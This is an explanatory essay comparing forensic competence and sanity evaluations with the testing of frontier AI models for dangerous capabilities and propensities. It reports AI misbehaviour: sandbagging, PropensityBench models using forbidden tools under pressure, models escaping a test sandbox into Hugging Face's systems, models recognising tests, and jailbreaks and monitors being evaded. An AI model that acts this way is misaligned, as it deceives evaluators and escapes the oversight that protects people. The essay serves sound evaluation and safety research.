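The best test would be a randomised trial of defendants whose lawyers or judges had raised both questions. Half would see a single examiner who answers both, and the other half would see one examiner about competence and another about sanity. Both groups would have the same legal protections, and researchers would compare the rates of each opinion between the groups.

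The trial could be small if it looked only at competence. If combining the questions caused the whole competence gap in Virginia, about 55 defendants in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The insanity gap is much smaller, so the trial would need about 2,350 defendants in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

Hawaii could run an even better version. In felony cases, its courts appoint three examiners who work for neither side and evaluate the same defendant independently. A court could randomly assign one to consider only competence and another to consider both questions. Differences between defendants could not explain any consistent difference between the two kinds of evaluation.

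Researchers would still need many cases, because examiners disagree even when they have the same assignment. In *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (The Jury Expert, 2013), Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini reviewed Hawaiian reports and found that all three examiners in a case agreed in 71 per cent of initial competence evaluations and 55 per cent of sanity evaluations. Examiners were more likely to disagree about sanity if the defendant had been abusing drugs or alcohol, or had committed a violent felony.

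Vermont's switch from compulsory combined examinations to competence-only ones offers a cheaper but weaker test. Lawyers could not choose the type of examination for each client under either rule, so their choices could not explain a change in the findings. A rise in findings of incompetence after the switch would suggest that combined examinations had kept them down, but would not prove it, because Vermont changed other rules at the same time.

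### How far the two opinions overlap

Competence and sanity opinions should be related to some extent, since the same illness can affect a defendant on the day of the offence and on the day of the examination. In 10,354 Virginia assessments, Wellbeloved-Stone and colleagues found that every element of the competence test correlated with every element of the insanity test. Most of the correlations were above 0.30, which is moderate. At 0.30, one opinion accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the other.

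Researchers had earlier tried to measure the overlap in 121 defendants whom courts had sent to a state hospital for evaluation before trial. They reported in 1990 that they could not tell how the two opinions were related, because examiners had marked most of the incompetent defendants "undetermined" on criminal responsibility. They did find that examiners relied on somewhat different evidence for the two opinions. Opinions on competence were modestly associated with a test of the relevant abilities, intellectual functioning and diagnosis. Opinions on responsibility were most strongly associated with diagnosis and with whether the defendant had hallucinations or delusions.

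The group's later paper, by Kois, Chauhan and two colleagues (2017), is more informative because it sorted combined evaluations by the examiner's opinions on both competence and sanity. Most earlier research had treated all competent defendants as one group and all sane defendants as another. The researchers analysed 2,751 evaluations, including only 21 randomly drawn cases from each of the five busiest examiners to limit their influence.

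| Pair of opinions | More likely for defendants with |
|---|---|
| Competent and sane | The most common pair, and the usual point of comparison |
| Incompetent and sane | A developmental disorder, or an organic disorder (one with a physical cause in the brain) |
| Competent and insane | A psychotic, mood or organic disorder, or an earlier stay in a psychiatric hospital |
| Incompetent and insane | Greater age, or a psychotic, developmental or organic disorder |

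Defendants who were not under the influence of drugs or alcohol during the offence, and those with no earlier convictions, were also more likely to receive an opinion of insanity, whether or not they were competent.

Some of this is to be expected, given the legal tests. A person with a developmental disorder may find it hard to follow a trial but still know that it is wrong to hit someone. A man who was psychotic at the time of the offence may be on medication by the trial and able to work with his lawyer. Organic disorder was the only factor consistently associated with impairment on both questions, perhaps because brain damage and dementia seldom clear up between the offence and the trial.

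Examiners also do not treat psychosis as proof of incompetence. Zapf and Roesch (2012), in a handbook chapter for lawyers, cite research in which examiners judged only about half of the psychotic defendants they evaluated to be incompetent. Overall, the evidence suggests that examiners who answer both questions distinguish between them, but it does not show that they answer each exactly as they would have answered it alone.

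### Sanity opinions on defendants who seem incompetent

The hospital examiners in the 1990 study mostly withheld an opinion on responsibility when they thought a defendant incompetent. Chauhan and colleagues found that Virginia's examiners, by contrast, gave an opinion on sanity in about 87 per cent of the combined cases in which they considered the defendant incompetent. The researchers took these opinions from the form, however, and do not know how many also reached the court in a written report.

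Examiners in a more recent survey disapproved of this. Kois, Meaux and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluators' experiences with combined competence to proceed and mental state evaluations*, surveyed 43 practitioners, who said that combined evaluations made up 29 per cent of their competence and sanity referrals. Only ten (23 per cent) said that their jurisdiction had specific rules for conducting them. The others presumably had to decide for themselves what to do when a defendant seemed incompetent halfway through.

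They tended to think that a defendant who seems incompetent cannot consent to a sanity evaluation, so the examiner should not submit a sanity report on him. They also leaned towards writing up the two opinions separately. But they agreed to some extent that such a defendant can still provide useful information for a later sanity evaluation.

The survey was small and relied on what people said about their own work. The Virginia forms were at least 14 years older than the survey, so practice may have improved. It is equally possible that examiners still do what they say they should not, particularly when a court orders both opinions and no rule forbids the practice.

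A court can order a competence examination without the defendant's consent, and according to the summary of the 2015 study, examiners may too easily treat that order as permission to ask about sanity. But a defendant who cannot follow a complicated trial may still understand that a psychiatrist wants to ask about the night of the offence and that he can refuse. The examiner therefore has to assess his ability to consent separately from his competence to stand trial.

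Kois and colleagues recommend statutes that tell examiners not to submit a sanity opinion when they think the defendant is incompetent, require separate reports, and specify who may see each one. The 2017 paper had already recommended two reports, with a message telling the court that they are separate to protect the defendant against self-incrimination. It acknowledged that this could cause a problem, because a competence report that mentions the sanity examination alerts the prosecutor that an insanity defence may be coming. The paper left open whether that counts as incriminating.

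### How often judges follow the examiner

Judges rarely disagree with examiners about competence, which makes any effect of combining the questions matter more. Zapf and Roesch put agreement above 90 per cent, and say that where the court appoints a single examiner it often simply accepts the report. Freedman cites a 2004 study by Zapf and others in which judges followed the expert's recommendation in 99.7 per cent of cases.

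Judges may agree with examiners so often because the examiners are usually right and neither side sees anything to dispute. But a judge who has one report and no hearing is unlikely to notice that the examiner might have reached a different opinion in a different kind of evaluation. If combining the evaluations does make examiners less likely to find defendants incompetent, most of that reduction will carry through to the courts' decisions.

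Judges in Hawaii have three examiners' opinions to compare, and according to The Jury Expert, they usually follow the majority on competence. They are far more likely to depart from it when the examiners split two to one, and when they do depart from it, they mostly find the defendant incompetent. They overrule examiners more often on sanity, typically to find the defendant sane. A judge found a defendant insane when most of the examiners thought him sane in only one of 91 cases.

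### The case for combining

The practical argument for a combined evaluation is that examiners are scarce and much of the work is the same. NRI's *Competency to Stand Trial Evaluations* (2026) found that 21 of the 40 states and territories that responded had a waiting list for competence evaluations. In the 17 that gave figures, an average of 183 adults were waiting in a typical month, though the median was 80 and Georgia had 1,152. If each of these people needed a second appointment with a second examiner, the wait would probably grow.

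The two examinations also share records. Faubion and Foley (2016), in *Evaluating defendants for competency and sanity*, describe the work in Texas using an invented defendant, Edward Smith. Smith has hit his mother with a baseball bat during an argument about seeing a psychiatrist. The examiner will want the police report for both questions. For competence, the examiner will also want Smith's treatment records from the jail and notes on how he behaves there. For sanity, the examiner will also want his earlier psychiatric records, witness statements and any drug tests from after the arrest. One examiner who reads all of these records will understand Smith's illness better than two who each read half.

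In the Virginia figures, an average evaluation took 7.8 hours, with 2.5 for the interview, 1.8 for gathering information and 3.5 for writing the report. If a second examiner had to repeat the whole interview and all the information gathering, combining the two evaluations would save roughly four hours per defendant. It would save much less writing time, at least for examiners who follow the advice to produce two reports.

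But this saving exists only if the case needs both opinions. Faubion and Foley estimate that defendants claim insanity in about 1 per cent of felony cases and succeed in about a quarter of those. A state that routinely combined the evaluations would pay for many sanity opinions that nobody used. Those opinions might also be based on incomplete files, since Virginia's examiners had received witness statements in only 36 per cent of evaluations.

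The strongest argument for combining the examinations is that evidence on sanity fades, so a late sanity examination has less to work from. Drug tests in particular have to happen soon after the arrest. Delay affects competence examinations too, although a late one can still give a valid answer. VTDigger's *Competency hearing dispute lands mental health commissioner in contempt of court* (2023) reported that defence lawyers in Vermont had difficulty finding clients again after six months to bring them to an evaluation, by which time the evidence that had raised the doubt about their competence could have changed.

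Texas's approach keeps most of these advantages. According to Faubion and Foley, courts there often order both reports together, but the examiner may give an opinion on sanity only after finding the defendant competent, and must do so in a separate report. Examiners in Virginia's combined evaluations considered about 86 per cent of defendants competent. Under the Texas rule, they could have assessed the sanity of those defendants immediately, using the records they already had, and withheld an opinion on sanity for the other 14 per cent. The examiner could still collect evidence on that 14 per cent straight away, as Vermont's 2021 act required. Most of them would not wait long for the rest of the evaluation, since 75 to 90 per cent of incompetent defendants regain competence within about six months of starting treatment. The Texas rule does not stop one opinion from influencing the other,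 because the same examiner still forms both.

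## Making the capability finding

To make a capability finding, testers choose a harm and a threshold, then pick tasks that represent the harm. They get the model to perform those tasks as well as it can, compare the results with what people achieve without the model, and state their conclusion and how uncertain it is. Most of the difficulty is in interpreting low scores, which may reflect the limits of the model or only the limits of the testing.

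### Choosing the harm, the threshold and the tasks

The question "Can this model help make a biological weapon?" is too vague to test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, advises evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the person or group who might cause it, what they already have, and the bottleneck the model would remove. A state laboratory already has equipment and experts that a novice lacks, so a model that helps the novice a great deal may hardly help the laboratory.

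The developer also sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 did.

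These definitions appear in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic concedes there that many models already pass CB-2 if it is read very literally, because they make expert teams more productive in general. It instead reads the threshold as requiring help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and says it will probably revise the wording. That reading is sensible, but a threshold constrains a developer less if the developer decides what it means while judging a model against it.

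Testers cannot ask novices to build a real weapon, so they need stand-ins. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes three common approaches:

- Compare the new model with one that the developer has already assessed. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.
- Test a particular skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique.
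- Simulate a large part of the attack safely, and see how often novices succeed with and without the model.

The first approach takes little work but carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. The second works only if the experts found the right bottleneck. A simulation doesn't depend on the earlier assessment or the experts' choice of bottleneck, but it takes much longer and still leaves out parts of a real attack.

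### Drawing out full ability

Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability, and it can greatly change a test result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

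Refusals can also hide an ability. If a released model declines a tester's request to plan an attack, it scores zero because of its safeguards, even if it could plan one. A criminal might talk the model out of refusing, or steal its weights and train the refusals away. Developers therefore also test a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines as one without any safeguards. A competence examiner does something similar by teaching a defendant what perjury is before deciding whether he can follow a trial.

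Anthropic ran its automated biology and chemistry tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview from different points in training, and on a helpful-only version. It reported the highest score on each test, which suits an estimate of the model's maximum capability. The slower tests with human experts used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, and Anthropic used the automated scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model. It also admitted that it found oversights late in testing that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and outsiders with less time and access are likely to miss more.

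### Comparing the model with people and other tools

Testers measure how much a model adds to an ordinary web search by running uplift trials, in which some participants use the model and others do not.

CSIS describes two trials with different results. In one, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the model group would have. In the other trial, 153 people did laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the several stages. The trials measured different abilities, so both results can be right. The second result does not rule out an effect, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

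Anthropic measures uplift against a baseline of the tools available in 2023. If it compared each model with the previous year's instead, every new model might seem to add only a little, even as the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

### No successes in 60 trials

A single success can prove an ability. If a model breaks into a practice network once, it can break into that network, even if it failed many times before. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much.

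Testers still have to check how a model succeeded. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models took information that helped them cheat on the test. A high score obtained this way would not have shown that they had the skills the test was meant to measure, although the escape demonstrated a more alarming ability.

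Failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose the company with the invented software model, which got into eight of ten practice networks, also tests it on a copy of a well-defended bank network. The model fails in all 60 trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, testers usually set that chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

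(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/60 = 5 per cent

After *n* failures and no successes, the upper 95 per cent limit on the true success rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is reasonably large. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The exact limit here is 4.9 per cent.

| True success rate | Chance of no successes in 60 trials | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts by an attacker |
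|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 63% |
| 2% | 30% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 99% |

A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would therefore pass this test more often than not, yet an attacker who could make 100 attempts would probably get in. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the testers would need about 300 failures without a success, and for 0.1 per cent about 3,000. If each trial takes hours, that would mean hundreds or thousands of hours of testing.

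The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and equally difficult. If the company had instead tried six bank networks ten times each, the ten attempts on one network might all fail for the same reason. The sixty attempts could then provide as little evidence about a seventh network as six independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 39 per cent. The limit does not account for better elicitation either. Repeating the original GPT-4 Turbo test thousands of times would have given a very precise estimate of 5 per cent without revealing the 71 per cent achieved with better elicitation.

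Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities. This is strictly true, but for misuse, as they accept, testers only need to do better than the likely attackers. If skilled testers fail after months of working with a helpful-only version and training it further, an amateur with the public version will probably fail too. The argument is weaker if the attacker is a government with its own experts. It is weaker still if the worry is that the model will act by itself, because the model might use an ability that no tester found.

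### When a threshold cannot be ruled out

Testers often have too little evidence to show whether a model has reached a threshold. They may then report that the threshold "cannot be ruled out". This is a finding about the strength of the evidence, and it commits them to saying what evidence points each way and what further test could settle the question. Under a cautious policy, the developer then applies the safeguards required for a model that has reached the threshold, and the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that the model lacks the ability.

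Anthropic took roughly this position on Mythos Preview and CB-1. It said it was "hard to be confident" whether the model reached that level, but that the model could give specific, actionable information and might save even experts substantial time. It therefore applied filters that check conversations as they happen, and limited who could get an exemption. It did say that the model did not reach CB-2, citing its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. By September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

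A finding that a capability "cannot be ruled out" is a useful warning the first time a developer reports it. If it appears for every new model, it no longer helps distinguish between them, so testers also need to say what has changed since the previous model.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has put less emphasis on whether each test rules a threshold in or out, and more on its overall assessment of risk. Anthropic says it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold if it already has the necessary safeguards. This saves effort, and the answer may not affect that release. But the answer would matter a great deal if someone stole the weights, or if the company later wanted to relax the safeguards. This is a good reason to complete the capability finding even when the immediate decision does not depend on it.

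### When tests saturate

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. If the invented model had broken into all ten practice networks, the company would know that the model could handle networks of that kind, but not how much harder a network it could handle. The guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (April 2026) finds that broad knowledge tests are increasingly saturated and recommends harder tests of reasoning and novel problem-solving. Those tests will also need replacing as models improve.

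Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview saturates many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests, so the company had to rely more on noisy, backward-looking performance trends and subjective reports from its own staff. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the threshold range for harmful manipulation on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those are fair reasons for doubt, but a reader could take "inconclusive" as mildly reassuring. "Cannot be ruled out" would have been clearer.

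### How examiners detect feigned incompetence

A low score may also be deliberate. Defendants have a motive to seem unfit for trial. In *A Literature Analysis of the Inventory of Legal Knowledge*, Danzer and Wasser (2021) report estimates that 10 to 50 per cent of defendants in competence cases feign, with 20 per cent the most common figure.

The Inventory of Legal Knowledge tests whether a defendant is pretending not to know how courts work. An examiner reads out 61 true-or-false statements and tells the defendant after each answer whether it was right. Someone who knows nothing and guesses should get about half right. A score below 24 suggests that the defendant knows the answers and is avoiding them, although someone who only guessed would score that low about one time in 27.

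In the studies that Danzer and Wasser reviewed, this below-chance rule wrongly identified nobody as feigning but missed 18 to 43 per cent of feigners. It probably misses far more in practice. Fewer than 1 per cent of people in clinical and forensic samples score that low, so if about 20 per cent of the people in those samples were feigning, the rule would catch fewer than one feigner in 20.

The inventory's standard cutoff of 47 catches more feigners but also flags honest people. It flagged 14 per cent of them in a study of real defendants and 21 per cent in a clinical sample. Genuinely incompetent defendants averaged 40.6, which is below the cutoff. If 20 of 100 defendants were feigning and the cutoff caught them all, at the 14 per cent rate it would also flag about 11 of the 80 honest defendants, so more than a third of those flagged would be honest. Danzer and Wasser therefore want examiners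 to treat a low score as a reason to investigate, using several tests and other records.

Some competence instruments include scales for detecting feigning, which look for rare or unusually severe symptoms. *Evaluating Competency to Stand Trial with Evidence-Based Practice* (2009) compares three instruments and finds that only one, the ECST-R, has such scales. Its first author, Rogers, designed the ECST-R and discloses a small royalty on it. Examiners agree almost perfectly when they score these scales, but this does not show how often the scales are right. The first evaluation can also miss feigning. Palo Alto University's *High Base Rate of Feigning Detected Among Defendants Committed for Competency Restoration* describes a study that found suspected feigning about as common after a finding of incompetence as before trial.

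### Sandbagging in models

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested the below-chance idea on three small language models. Each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so guessing would score 10 per cent. When Cacioli told the models to underperform, none scored significantly below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6 per cent. Two models largely ignored the instruction. The third mostly chose options E and F, whatever the question, which sometimes raised its score because the right answer happened to be E.

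Two of the models could avoid right answers when Cacioli asked them to pick the least likely option, and one scored as low as 2.4 per cent. The below-chance rule therefore failed because the models did not underperform in the way it assumes, though larger models might. Cacioli suggests looking for odd patterns of answers instead, but the follow-up *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a sophisticated model could make its pattern look normal too.

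Testers had more to work with in a larger exercise but still did badly. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team prepare five models, two of which were made to underperform on some tests, and asked a second team to find those two. After 160 hours, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

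Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both underperforming models. Training also improved some honest models, which is why using it for detection led to false accusations. These hardly matter for a capability finding, since any improvement shows what the model can do, whatever caused the earlier low score. Competence examiners have no equivalent to this training, so they have to decide whether a defendant is feigning.

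This remedy has limits. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and such models may be easier to restore than one that underperforms without such training. All the tests had clear right answers, and training on different tasks did not work. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can demonstrate a task that no human knows how to do.

A model's tendency to sandbag is a propensity, so it belongs in the safety finding. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to study this tendency even when nobody knows the model's true ability on a dangerous task. The researchers take harmless questions that the model has already answered correctly, lead it to believe that the questions stand in for a dangerous-capability test, give it a motive to do badly, and see whether its score falls. A lower score shows that the model may sandbag under those conditions, but not that it did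 so on any real test.

In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging. It also described the model as among the most capable it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows, and considered this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The lack of detected sandbagging is therefore only modestly reassuring.

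### What access outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators can check a developer's capability finding only if they can repeat enough of the work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including from helpful-only versions and with filters off | Also train the model on their own data, and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | Also inspect and change its internal workings |
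| Information on the developer's own tests | Brief statements about the results | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators often get much less. Charnock and colleagues report that those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week.

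More access brings risks, because an evaluator who can retrain a model could misuse it or leak what they learn. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks at AL2, for example by keeping the weights on their own servers, and they consider that level feasible today. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk.

The level of access an evaluator needs also depends on the conclusion they hope to support. AL1 is enough to show that a model can do something, but an evaluator should not conclude from failures at AL1 that the model lacks an ability. To support that conclusion, they should have at least AL2, since retraining was the only method that reliably restored hidden performance in the auditing exercise.

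## Making the safety finding

A capability finding does not establish how much harm a model will do in use. To judge that, testers need evidence about what the model tends to do when it has the chance to cause harm, and about whether the safeguards would stop it. For the invented software model, the three unprompted break-ins in 500 repair jobs are evidence about its tendencies, and the two successes in 100 attempts to get past its protections are evidence about its safeguards.

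Which evidence matters more depends on where the danger comes from. If a criminal asks for help with an attack, the refusals and filters have to work. If the danger is that the model will break into a server during an ordinary repair job, a filter on requests won't help, because the customer's request is harmless. Only the model's own restraint and the monitor can prevent the break-in.

### What models do under pressure

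*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured propensity separately from capability by giving models simulated versions of dangerous tools. A model could use a tool simply by choosing it, without any skill in hacking or chemistry.

Each scenario gives the model a job in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security or self-proliferation (behaviour such as copying itself or dominating other AI agents). Two tools could finish the job. One is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and explain the damage it would do. The researchers rigged the safe tool to return an error every time, and told the model that it was not at fault. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. Until it uses the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages of rising pressure from increasingly senior people, over matters such as a deadline or plans to replace the model. Language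 models generated the scenarios from the researchers' outlines, and human reviewers checked them. The researchers ran each of the 979 scenarios with each of six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point, averaged over the four fields. These are the results for six of the 12 models:

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
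|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool about six times as often. For the last column, the researchers gave the forbidden tool a blander name but left its function and the warnings unchanged. The new name nearly quadrupled o4-mini's score, which suggests its caution depended more on an alarming name than on the consequences described in the warning.

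These scores are more useful for comparing models and finding out what makes their behaviour worse. They don't measure how often models break rules in ordinary use, because the safe tool fails even in the runs without pressure, and a task can last 156 turns, which gives the model many chances to break the rule. The result for o3 therefore doesn't mean that it does something forbidden in one ordinary job out of ten.

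But models do meet impossible tasks outside PropensityBench. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of such cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some.

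PropensityBench covers models from 2024 and 2025. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides case studies of newer ones. In its experiments, leading models working as autonomous agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud. A case study can show that a model will behave badly in some situation, but it gives little idea of how often the model would do so.

### Asking a model what it would do

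Another kind of test, which takes less work to run, describes a situation and asks the model what it would do or which action is right. In one example, the model is a babysitter and chooses between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are a poor guide to how the same model behaves as an agent, when software lets it use tools and act over many steps.

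Anyone who treats questionnaire answers as evidence of safety assumes that the model will behave as it answered once it has tools, and that its behaviour will carry over to the many real situations it meets. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mostly challenge the assumption about tools. A questionnaire might state that a company will replace the model tomorrow and ask, yes or no, whether the model would secretly copy itself. A working agent would come across the replacement in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and would have to infer what it meant. Nobody would have suggested that the agent copy itself, and with a keyboard and mouse it could in principle do anything a remote worker can.

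They acknowledge that whether answers predict agents' behaviour is an open empirical question. PropensityBench offers some support for this caution. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether the rules allowed the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99 per cent of the time on average, but then used it in 46.9 per cent of tasks under pressure. The comparison is imperfect because knowing a rule is different from predicting that one will keep it. Still, a tester who had only the answers could hardly have distinguished o3 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

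### Testing with and without safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test a model both before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail or someone steals the weights. The second shows whether the safeguards work, including against people trying to get round them.

A capability finding and a safety finding can each mislead without the other. A model may do no harm in a test of its safeguards because it lacks dangerous knowledge, so the test doesn't show that the safeguards would work in a later version that has it. Another model may refuse every dangerous request but still have extensive dangerous knowledge, which someone could extract by finding a way around the refusals.

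Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that are now old. They measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
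| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same level of knowledge, but GPT-4o complied far more often. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless questions as a stand-in. Their cutoffs for high knowledge (60 per cent) and high compliance (20 per cent) were arbitrary. The example shows how to combine the two tests, but it is not a reliable rating of the models.

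In 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without those additional safeguards. One capability finding can cover both, but each needs its own safety finding.

Red-teamers often report how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. According to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers needed roughly 40 times longer to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) from one model generation to the next, with the time rising from minutes to several hours. They could still bypass every system they tested. Several hours of skilled work will put off a casual user, but a determined group can spare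 the time, and if the group publishes its method, other people can copy it.

A safeguard can also stop working without anyone attacking it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time, and disclosing it retroactively worsened the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The safety finding therefore needs records showing that the filter was on, as well as red-teaming to test how well it works when it is on.

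### Models that recognise a test

Evidence about propensity is useful only if the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. By late 2026 this was harder to assume, because newer models showed more signs of recognising when they were being tested.

Suppose the software model recognised 400 of its 500 repair jobs as tests and behaved perfectly in them, so that all three break-ins came from the other 100. If real customers' jobs never look like tests, we should expect break-ins in 3 per cent of them, not the 0.6 per cent measured across all 500. Running another 5,000 tests of the same kind would not reveal the error. If the model recognised every test, a perfect record would be very weak evidence of how it would behave on customers' jobs.

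Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes several responses to this problem:

- Staff used the model for real work inside the company while monitors checked what it did. Real work cannot be a test that the model sees through, but it contains fewer strange or hostile situations than a test can.
- Researchers suppressed the activity inside the model that is associated with recognising tests, and measured how its behaviour changed. It cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions. Deception and power-seeking changed little.
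- Automated testers gave the model real tools on isolated computers, and sometimes copies of Anthropic's own code, to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic had not measured how much this helped.

Anthropic concluded that test recognition posed little risk to its assessment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes a similar conclusion in the company's August report, arguing that the effect could be considerable, and greater if the model is dangerous. The objection is serious because a model hiding dangerous tendencies would have the most reason to behave well in a test it recognised. Data from real work answers the objection well for situations that come up often at Anthropic, but poorly for rare, high-stakes situations, which may not have come up at all.

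### How capability enters the calculation

Even perfect evidence on propensity and safeguards would not settle how safe a model is, because the harm also depends on what the model can do. For harm that a model causes on its own initiative, a simple formula makes this clear:

expected harm per run = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × chance that nothing stops it

Suppose an older model attempts something harmful in 1 run in 10,000, where a run is one job from start to finish. If nothing intervened, 10 per cent of those attempts would succeed, and safeguards miss 20 per cent of the ones that would. The model's successor attempts harm half as often but is much better at it.

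| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Chance that it succeeds | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that nothing stops it | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful outcomes per million runs | 2 | 6 |

The newer model attempts harm less often than the older one but produces three times as many harmful outcomes per million runs. To return to two per million, the developer would have to reduce attempts to 1 in 60,000 runs, or improve the safeguards until they missed only about 7 per cent of attempts.

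The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- Every harmful outcome is equally bad. If the newer model can also do worse things, the developer has to multiply by the size of the harm.
- The success rate is the rate for the attempts the model actually makes. A model that acts only when its chances are good will succeed more often than its average test score suggests.
- The safeguards work equally well against both models. If the newer one is also better at avoiding the monitor, and the share missed rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the result is 12 per million.
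- People use both models equally. If they give the newer one ten times as many jobs, it causes 60 harmful outcomes for every two from the older one.

The average can be right even if runs are not independent, but independence affects how harmful outcomes are spread over time. At a rate of two per million, a million independent runs would have about an 86 per cent chance of at least one harmful outcome. If one unusual instruction triggers every attempt, there might be none for years and then hundreds in a week.

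The inputs are also very hard to measure. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an attempt to show with 95 per cent confidence that the model attempts harm less than once in 10,000 runs. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which changes matter than for producing a reliable number.

### Four combinations of ability and behaviour

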